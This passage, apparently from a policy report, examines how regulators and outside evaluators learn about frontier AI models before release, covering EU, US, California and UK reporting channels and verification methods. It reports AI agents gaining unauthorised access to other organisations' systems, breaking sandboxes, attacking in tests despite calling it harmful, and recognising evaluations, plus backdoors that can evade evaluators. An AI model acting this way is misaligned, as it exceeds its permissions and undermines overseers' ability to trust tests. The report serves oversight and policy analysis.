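| **Haiku 4.5's false police tip** | Nothing, because the release was long past | Nothing, for the same reason | An account in the autumn | A notice once Anthropic discovered the tip |
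| **GPT-6.1 Astra** | No report, because OpenAI shelved the model | A report, perhaps before the model failed its tests | The failed tests, soon after September | A notice when the model failed |

A quarterly report and rapid notice of listed signs would together cover all three events, though not always in time. The final documents would still be due at release, when outsiders need to know exactly what the public is getting. Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later when a full report would distract staff from containing an incident.

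### Reporting how AI helps to build AI

Quarterly reports could become too infrequent if AI speeds up the development of new models. If the pace of progress doubled, a three-month-old report would be as out of date as a six-month-old one is today. A regulator therefore needs some idea of how much of the research is done by AI.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported on October 26, in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted companies to disclose AI's role in developing their new models. The group aimed to give the US government a closer look at that role. At the time, a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

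The group had published a broader plan in August. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, shows how a reporting duty could work. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports, with figures that an auditor could check and an account of how people oversee the automated research. They would have to report any material change within four business days.

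Suppose a similar rule, with an equally short deadline, had covered agents reaching the internet without permission. If OpenAI's internal team had recognised what it saw on May 26 as reportable, a notice would have been due on June 1, almost six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Choosing the figures would be difficult. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count, but it could reach 90% without making research much faster if the company were short of computing power. More useful measures would be how often AI completes a whole experiment without help, how much of its work a person checks, and whether the time between comparable improvements is shrinking. Companies will regard all of these as sensitive, which is a good reason to file them in confidence.

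*Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, recommends that companies and industry bodies publish information about trends and risks in automated research, and that Congress legislate for transparency about how companies manage those risks. Publication would let outside researchers compare companies, but it would probably yield less detail than a confidential filing.

### False alarms and early versions

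Frequent tests for early signs will produce false alarms. Suppose eight developers each test five snapshots a month for ten precursor skills, producing 4,800 results a year. If six results reflect real new skills, and the tests flag all six plus 3% of the rest, the recipient will get about 150 alerts, 144 of them false.

Developers could repeat a positive test before reporting it. If the errors were independent, a second test would wrongly flag only 3% of the 144 false alarms again, leaving about four alongside the six real ones. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because a badly written test will often fail in the same way twice. Repeating a test also takes time, so for the zones nearest the red line it is better to send a provisional notice at once and correct it later if necessary.

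A result can also be correct for an early version and wrong for the final model. On July 19, a second unreleased OpenAI model regained access to internal systems that agents had compromised earlier. It was in the same family as the forthcoming Astra, but OpenAI stressed that it was a distinct model with different post-training. It could have been a serious mistake either to treat its behavior as a finding about Astra or to dismiss it as irrelevant.

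An early report can overstate or understate the final model's risk, because later training may remove a bad habit or add a dangerous skill. The report should include which snapshot was tested and what training remains, and the recipient should use it to decide what to retest. It is a poor basis for a public verdict on the final model, because training isn't finished.

### Leaks and overloaded recipients

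Pistillo and Stix discuss two dangers of early reports leaking. Test results could show hostile groups what is possible, and rivals who learn of a breakthrough might cut corners on safety to catch up. Because of the second danger, some researchers have suggested withholding detailed results until a model's release. Pistillo and Stix would instead rely on institutes that do not compete with developers and increase security from zone to zone, up to classifying the information if necessary.

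Institutes could also share less when they alert each other. Intelligence agencies write "tearlines", portions of a secret report that give its substance without revealing sources or methods. Similarly, one institute could tell another that a model had entered a certain zone without sharing the test questions or results.

Companies may worry less about spies than about being punished by the body that receives their information. Most AI safety institutes can't punish a developer, which makes it easier to be candid with them, but the EU's AI Office can. Pistillo and Stix suggest a firewall between the Office's safety staff and its enforcers, or protection for companies that report in good faith. The EU already gives full immunity from fines to the first company that supplies enough evidence to investigate a cartel. Immunity for AI developers would need limits, or a company could avoid punishment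 for carelessness by reporting it promptly.

Even a secure recipient needs enough staff to read what it receives. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit with the new powers over frontier models had 36 staff in July. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a similar figure, with 40 people working on AI safety. If each of the 144 false alarms in the example took two people one week to resolve, they would occupy five to six full-time staff all year. In the United States, the Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year.

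The agency's workload depends partly on how the rules are written. Quarterly reports from every developer would arrive in the same week unless the deadlines were staggered. A standard form would make it easier to spot what had changed since the last report. A small office could begin with a one-page notice for each model and request the full file only when something in the notice warranted it. Arnold and Llerena argue that a report does little good if it stays in a state agency with limited authority, so the rules should also let the agency pass it to officials who can act on it.

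## What governments now receive before release

Governments differ widely in what they can learn about a model before its release. The EU and California can compel developers to file documents, though the most detailed are due only around release. US and British testers often use a model before release, but only with the developer's consent. The table compares the main channels as they stood in early December 2026.

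| | EU AI Act | US framework under Executive Order 14409 | CAISI agreements | California's SB 53 | UK AISI testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of closed models that choose to take part | Companies that sign | Developers that train with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Companies that agree |
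| **What** | A notice, technical documentation, a safety report and incident reports | Use of the model | Use of the model | A safety framework, a report on each model, summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports | Use of the model |
| **When** | The notice within two weeks; the safety report by release, with some delay allowed | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Before and after release | The model report by release; summaries usually every three months | Often before release |
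| **To whom** | The AI Office | The federal government; the order names no single recipient | CAISI | The public, and the state's emergency office | UK AISI |
| **What stays secret** | Most of what developers file | The framework, the threshold and the results | Most results | Filings to the state, and redacted parts of public documents | Whatever the institute and the developer agree |
| **On refusal** | Fines, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model | No stated penalty, but the government has other powers | No penalty | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | No penalty |

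### The EU's duties and powers

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure, or of learning that the model will pass it.

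Developers plan the computing for a large training run in advance, so the two weeks may start before training does. The 90-day run on 100,000 chips in the earlier example performs 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second, so it passes 10²⁵ operations after about 250,000 seconds, on the third day. Even if the two weeks started only then, the notice would be due by about day 17, more than ten weeks before training ends.

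Developers submit the notice early, but it contains little information. It has to show that the model meets the threshold, and the developer may argue that the model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also add models to the group itself. It must publish a list of the models in the group, which would at least let outsiders see which models the stricter duties apply to.

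The details come later, under the Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets its legal duties. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signatories complete a standard form documenting each model's architecture, size, training methods, data, computing and energy use. The form is much more detailed than the public summary of training data, but the developer keeps it on file and gives the AI Office the confidential parts only on request.

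For a model with systemic risk, signatories must send two more documents without being asked. The first is the company's safety framework, its general rules for assessing and limiting serious risks. The company must have it in place within four weeks of the notice and send the AI Office a copy within five business days after that. The second is a Safety and Security Model Report on the particular model. It covers the risks the developer identified, its test results and safeguards, any reports from outside evaluators, and its reasons for going ahead.

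The model report is due by the time the model reaches the EU market. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends a shorter interim report first. Under these terms, the Office would have received a full report on GPT-4o within about three weeks of its launch. That is sooner than the public, which waited almost three months for the system card, but still too late to influence the launch.

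Developers may redact a model report only where national security law requires it. If the most revealing tests of a model are classified US government tests, the AI Office might therefore receive a report that omits them.

The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
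- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

These duties became enforceable on August 2, 2026, which made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator", according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The AI Office can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. A developer can be fined for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or denying access to the model.

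The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says they are less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU, so this account comes from the developers' side. It describes the Office's earlier approach as "very cooperative" and says the Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready.

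The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a reporting channel for businesses that build on the models, and a tool for whistleblowers, who can reveal problems that their company's filings leave out. The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about model security months before the attack on Hugging Face and that the company had ignored them. A regulator relying only on OpenAI's official reports might never have heard of those concerns.

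### What Executive Order 14409 offers

The US government has no comparable power to demand a safety report. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to complete two tasks.

The first was to develop classified benchmarks for a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The second was to design a voluntary framework with developers, which works like this:

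1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model early and strengthen their defences.
4. The wider release comes later.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before *public* release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still be within the terms.

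The benchmarks cover only cyber abilities. A model that scores below the NSA's threshold could still help someone make a biological weapon or deceive its users, so an assessor should not treat the lack of a government objection as a general safety finding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift in the focus of federal policy from whether models act on human values to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

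The same report, written for members of Congress, points out that major developers could decline to take part, the threshold could exclude models that matter, and 30 days could be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. If the scheme works well, federal systems will hold sensitive details about many advanced models, which would make those systems an attractive target.

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was complete. On August 4, more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to review it. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) reports that attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the framework may not have been entirely final. Only the companies at the meeting received the details.

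Officials also told the companies that the tests would not cover downloadable models for now. This is a significant omission because an early warning is especially valuable for a model that its developer can't withdraw. But a practical argument for the exclusion is that the best closed models are usually some months ahead of the best downloadable ones, so officials who test the closed models should see most dangerous cyber abilities there first.

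### The lawsuit over the framework

CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had still not published the framework. By then Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the nonprofit's argument that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, and which customers get them first, with no oversight from Congress or the public.

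In September the two sides agreed to narrow the request to four kinds of record: the framework, documents identifying the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse. On October 30 the government refused to release anything (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

The government did have to describe what it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), its index lists 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

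- a seven-page document dated July 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"
- a seven-page draft of the executive order, which the government cites as the record on legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming partners cleared to use a covered model before its release

The first of those messages is from June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, and the last is from September 17. The government was therefore already clearing partners to use a covered model while it was still writing the rules. Outsiders learned this only because the law required an index, which, like a developer's marked redactions, shows that material was withheld.

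The index does not name the models or companies, or explain how officials make their decisions. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders cannot tell whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

### Refusing a voluntary request

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. A June article in Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the government couldn't lawfully have required approval unless an existing law or a new one from Congress allowed it, and that courts would quickly block any attempt.

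On June 12, ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic took them offline. This did not require a licensing system. OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 later that month, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners on June 26. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

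The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the framework voluntary in name only. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to agree. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, similarly told Gao that a company has no real room to refuse if the White House decides its model threatens national security. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its standards for judging models and its basis for restricting Anthropic's.

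The Center often opposes the administration. Conner wrote both its article and the list of open questions, so the two pieces are not independent evidence. The Center's case that there was a threat is also circumstantial. OpenAI might have agreed without one, and the Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the dates support its main point, that a developer considering a refusal has to allow for what the government could do under other laws.

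A model's release history is hard to interpret. If a developer launches first to a small group, officials may have found something dangerous, or they may only have wanted more time. Their later decision to approve the model is also ambiguous, because the test results and the standard for approval are both secret.

### CAISI and the September accord

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's civilian testing body, access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the James Madison Institute, a think tank, reported that many of the other leading developers had just joined them. The institute warned that a compulsory checkpoint could become a political tool. It preferred the voluntary approach, in which companies share models with major new abilities a few weeks before release.

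That would be quick and require no new law. But the Congressional Research Service notes that under the early agreements, neither CAISI nor the companies had to tell the public about the tests. If CAISI found a serious problem and the developer released the model anyway, outsiders might never know. They usually learn what CAISI found only if the developer describes it in a system card or the government publishes it.

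The centre's independence is also in question. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. White House officials also influence which models reach the public, so an assessor given one of the centre's findings should ask whether those officials saw or changed it first.

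In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate White House safety accord on internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced some after meeting the companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company will form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*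 that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because the committees belong to the companies' own boards, an auditor could find a serious problem without the government ever being told.

### California, other states and Congress

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The run in the earlier example would pass that mark after about 29 days. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

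A large developer must publish a safety framework. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in them. The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Smaller developers above the computing threshold publish a more basic report.

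SB 53 also covers models that nobody outside the company can use yet. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office. No other channel in the table requires regular reports on internal use, but the value of these reports depends on the developer's own assessments. If a company never considered whether its agents might break out of a test, its summaries would not cover that risk.

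All developers above the computing threshold must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition covers four situations:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
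- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The attack on Hugging Face fits these categories poorly. There were no reports of deaths or injuries, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth category might apply, and OpenAI could have argued that its agents got past restrictions without deceiving anyone, or that the attack didn't materially raise catastrophic risk. The company could therefore have decided in good faith that it had nothing to report. This is why Arnold and Llerena object to rules that apply only after someone has made such a judgment.

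Developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material they removed and justify removing it. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from the state's public records law, but the public will get an anonymised annual summary of the incident reports starting in 2027.

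That arrangement should protect companies that report candidly, but it may reveal little to outsiders. Only a few developers are large enough to face all the duties, so a summary that describes an unusual incident in any detail could identify the company. If the office describes incidents very generally to avoid this, researchers may learn only how many there were.

New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, so a company working in both states will probably have to plan around New York's deadline. Illinois also has a frontier AI law. Gao reports that OpenAI would like states such as these to adopt similar rules, which Congress could then turn into a single national standard. Anthropic opposes any federal law that overrides state safety laws unless the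 federal law is at least as strong.

Congress has not passed such a standard. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals pending in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. They differ in how much the regulator would know before release:

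- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to close the gaps in the current channels, because evaluators inside a company could see failed tests and internal models that no release document describes. The bill looks unlikely to pass, since according to Duball, President Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse.

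### Voluntary testing in Britain

UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, has no legal power to demand a model. Developers give it access to models under voluntary agreements, often before release and sometimes with the safeguards off. In return, specialists evaluate the model for free and may find a problem in time for the developer to fix it. Each agreement determines what the institute may publish.

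*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on September 9 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. The decision caused fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models.

Anthropic had let the institute test earlier models, so an assessor can learn more from its refusal than from the silence of a company that has never taken part. The refusal is still weak evidence that the model is dangerous. A company might refuse because of a tight launch schedule, a disagreement over terms or a limit set by the US government, none of which would mean that the model was unusually risky. An assessor cannot check the last possibility because the US government's framework is unpublished. If the framework does restrict sharing with other governments, Anthropic may have had little choice.

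The refusal was temporary. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which UK AISI published in December, includes results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November. An assessor who relied on the September story would wrongly conclude that the institute had lost access to Anthropic's models. But the episode shows that the arrangement is fragile. The institute could not examine one important model before release, and British law gave it no way to require access.

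### What the channels have revealed so far

The US government has had the clearest effect on releases. It restricted two Anthropic models and delayed the broad launch of GPT-5.6, so officials evidently learned enough to worry them. They have also reviewed AI companies' recent findings about weaknesses in cryptography and judged that these were not "an immediate and widespread threat". The benchmarks and results are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials caught a real danger in June or overreacted.

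Britain has less power over releases but publishes more about what it finds. Gao notes that before the White House meeting in August, UK AISI had warned of deception and autonomous attacks by leading models on a scale not seen before. According to AISI's December report, the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which makes good behaviour in those tests less reassuring.

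The EU's AI Office has mostly received information after the event. OpenAI told it about the attack on Hugging Face and filed a report on its agents' takeover of a German wiki, but both came too late for the Office to prevent the incidents. The answers to the Office's August requests may be much more useful, because they should show which companies had finished their risk assessments and which had only promised to. The public would find this out only if the Office published some of what it learned.

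It is too early to judge California's system from outside. The state may already have received a year of summaries about internal use, but the public will not see them. The first annual summary of incidents will be an early test of whether the law defines "incident" too narrowly. If the summary lists none for 2026, a year in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, lawmakers should probably widen the definition.

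### Where secrecy helps and where it does harm

Some secrecy makes these channels work better. A developer is more likely to report an embarrassing test result to officials if rivals, customers and opponents in court won't see it. Publishing a newly found software flaw before anyone has fixed it would help attackers. Secrecy also keeps test questions out of training data, so memorised answers should affect results on the NSA's classified benchmarks less than they did on ExploitBench.

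These are good reasons to protect test questions, results and company filings, but they apply much less to the rules. The EU published its Code of Practice in full and keeps most of what companies file under it confidential, and California does much the same. Executive Order 14409 uses the word "classified" for the benchmarks, not the framework, so the order did not itself require the framework to be secret. The government may have put sensitive material such as the threshold into those seven pages, but it is hard to see how the timetable or the confidentiality terms could help an attacker, especially as the order had already outlined them publicly.

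The government's reasons for withholding the other records vary in strength. It derived the names of trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists, which businesses commonly treat as trade secrets. That is a reason to withhold the names, but not the criteria for choosing them. The draft order discusses legal authority, and lawyers' advice to officials is often privileged. But if the government has a legal basis for influencing the release of private products, it could state that basis in a sentence without publishing the advice.

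Secret criteria also invite suspicion of favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines a president approving one political party as a trusted partner before an election while excluding the other, or holding back one company's model while a competitor launches. It offers no evidence that either has happened. But outsiders couldn't easily tell if it had, so even an administration that chose fairly would have trouble proving it.

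Smaller developers probably suffer most from unpublished rules. The companies at the August meeting know what the framework contains, but a start-up that wasn't there can't tell whether its next model will be covered without asking the government and revealing the model. It also can't plan its launch date or funding around a review of unknown length. A large company can sell its older models while it waits, but a start-up may have only one product. If the government picks trusted partners from developers' customer lists, a start-up with few customers among banks or utilities may also find it harder to nominate suitable partners.

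Published rules can also burden small companies, but lawmakers can limit that burden openly. SB 53 spares start-ups most of the paperwork by setting a $500 million revenue threshold, which anyone can read and dispute.

Governments could reduce the harm from secrecy without exposing any company's results. They could publish how many models they tested, how long the reviews took, how many releases they delayed and what general kinds of risk they examined. For the US framework, those numbers would show whether the June delays were exceptional or had become routine. Outsiders could still judge the quality of the tests only if someone independent examined both the tests and the models.

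## Verifying disclosures through outside testing and investigation

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, they found a set that the search had missed. It revealed a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

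A reader of the July account could not have known an incident was missing. The error was found because people outside the company were about to see the records. Verification means checking a disclosure against evidence the developer did not select, and it can catch honest mistakes as well as false statements.

### Access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what an outside evaluator needs into access to the model, information about it and time. More of one does not fully make up for a lack of another. Without access to the model's internals, an evaluator who has the whole training dataset could still miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. An evaluator who gets hundreds of pages of documents with four days left won't have time to read them all.

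With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought. Grey-box access also lets them fine-tune the model and see some of its workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token. White-box access lets them see and change the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

Token probabilities help testers measure behaviour that is too rare to find by asking. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has only a 9.5% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). A tester with grey-box access can feed the model that answer and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to get the rate. This works only for an answer the tester already has in mind, so it doesn't replace open-ended searching.

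Charnock and colleagues combine the three needs into three access levels.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Black-box access, including training snapshots, a helpful-only version and the chain of thought | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities and control over how the model picks tokens | Also full white-box access and direct access to the safety filters |
| **Information** | Hazardous topics in the training data; the standing instructions; the safeguards and how well they perform; brief statements about internal tests | Also the methods behind the developer's own tests and the settings it uses in service | Also a detailed breakdown of the data, and full internal test reports and transcripts |
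| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Suitable for** | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in ability | A launch that depends on the result |
| **Main security cost** | An evaluator could misuse a version without safeguards | Token probabilities can reveal the model's architecture, and a leak could expose ways round its safeguards | An evaluator could reconstruct parts of the model, and leaked safety data would help attackers |

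Developers can reduce the security risks of outside testing by letting evaluators work through an interface, which keeps the weights on the company's servers, and by giving them accounts that expire. They can keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised reading room. Confidentiality agreements add a legal penalty for leaks, though they can also stop an evaluator from publishing.

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum and AL2 as the current state of the art, though they accept that others may read the Code differently. They call AL2 the state of the art partly because developers have already granted some of its elements, including fine-tuning and token probabilities. Those examples come from different companies and years, so they are weak evidence that a developer would grant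 everything in AL2 for one new model. Charnock and colleagues still consider AL2 clearly within reach, because they think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and expect existing safeguards to handle any that remain. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

### How long evaluators get

The same paper's summary gives review periods ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days. The top of that range may be hypothetical, because Charnock and colleagues found no company in their detailed discussion that appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 days. UK AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

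The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR had ten for Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and ten for Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). The Code allows exceptions, so this does not show that Anthropic broke it, but the shorter period limited what METR could do. In one to three weeks, evaluators can mostly run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. They rarely have time to design a new test or repair one that failed.

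Testers are sometimes limited by a shortage of hard tasks rather than by time with the model. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find out quickly the most the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and an extra two weeks with the same tasks would not have helped much. It concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone.

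A longer review also has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model. METR's observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 date from September 23, 47 days before its release. In a later report, METR calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early". An assessor should therefore ask for a short repeat test on the final version, even after a thorough review of an earlier one.

### Which evidence can check which claim

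Outsiders can check some claims with an ordinary customer account, and others only with the developer's help.

| Developer's claim | What a checker needs | How an error would show |
|---|---|---|
| "The model scores 80% on this public test" | A customer account and the test's code and prompts | Repeat runs give a clearly different score |
| "Our safeguards stop most attacks" | The released product and permission to attack it | Attacks succeed more often than the developer reported |
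| "The model lacks this dangerous ability" | A version without safeguards, preferably with fine-tuning | The evaluator gets the model to succeed |
| "We tested the version we released" | Both versions, or records that identify them | The records or outputs don't match |
| "We found no other incidents" | Transcripts and security logs | A separate search finds one |
| "Safety staff could have delayed the launch" | Meeting records, private interviews and protected whistleblowers | Staff describe a decision that the written policy doesn't allow |

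Internal records are often too large for anyone to read. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all the known cases is reassuring, but the first stage would have discarded any incident that left none of those signs, and the second stage relied on one of the developer's own models. An outside investigator could check both stages with little effort by using a different tool to review a random sample of the discarded transcripts.

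Evaluators also rely on what developers tell them. For Mythos 5.1, METR's main evidence included scores that Anthropic supplied on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a small number of its own tests. An evaluator can therefore reach an independent judgement using facts that come mostly from the developer. In an earlier case described by Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could not verify this, but a specific statement is useful because later evidence could prove it wrong.

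Interviews are most useful for questions that are hard to settle from records, such as whether a launch date affected the choice of tests. The assessor should choose whom to interview and speak to them without a manager present. Whistleblowers can raise matters that an interviewer didn't know to ask about. For example, OpenAI staff reportedly warned the company about model security before the attack on Hugging Face, and they could have told an assessor too. One employee sees only part of a company and may have a grievance, so the assessor should use their account to decide which records to request.

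Questioning a model is a poor alternative to testing it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put Mythos 5 in simulated versions of a cybersecurity test. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

### The case of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, together with Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards. In the system card, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low and placed the model below the CB-2 threshold for biological and chemical weapons. As part of the biology evidence, teams worked with the model for up to 16 hours on a research problem. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above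 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentator's review of the card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the CB-2 decision and tentatively with the "low" rating, but complains that the card doesn't make clear what biology result would have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz rejects a third decision, that the model had not reached Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A few days before the release, METR had used internal information to estimate that AI was making this research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times, which gave readers a number to compare with the company's decision. METR (2026) reported a less direct finding in its pre-release summary, which was based mainly on use of the model and a little information from Anthropic. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to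 check.

The card's figures on sandbox behaviour are especially useful. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and that the model used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

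*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how Anthropic measured the second rate, which concerns evaluation awareness. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal state reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge gave a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant both that the model treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to something it chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

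UK AISI tested a pre-release version and published its findings on December 2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how the properties that let people oversee AI systems are generally weakening. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

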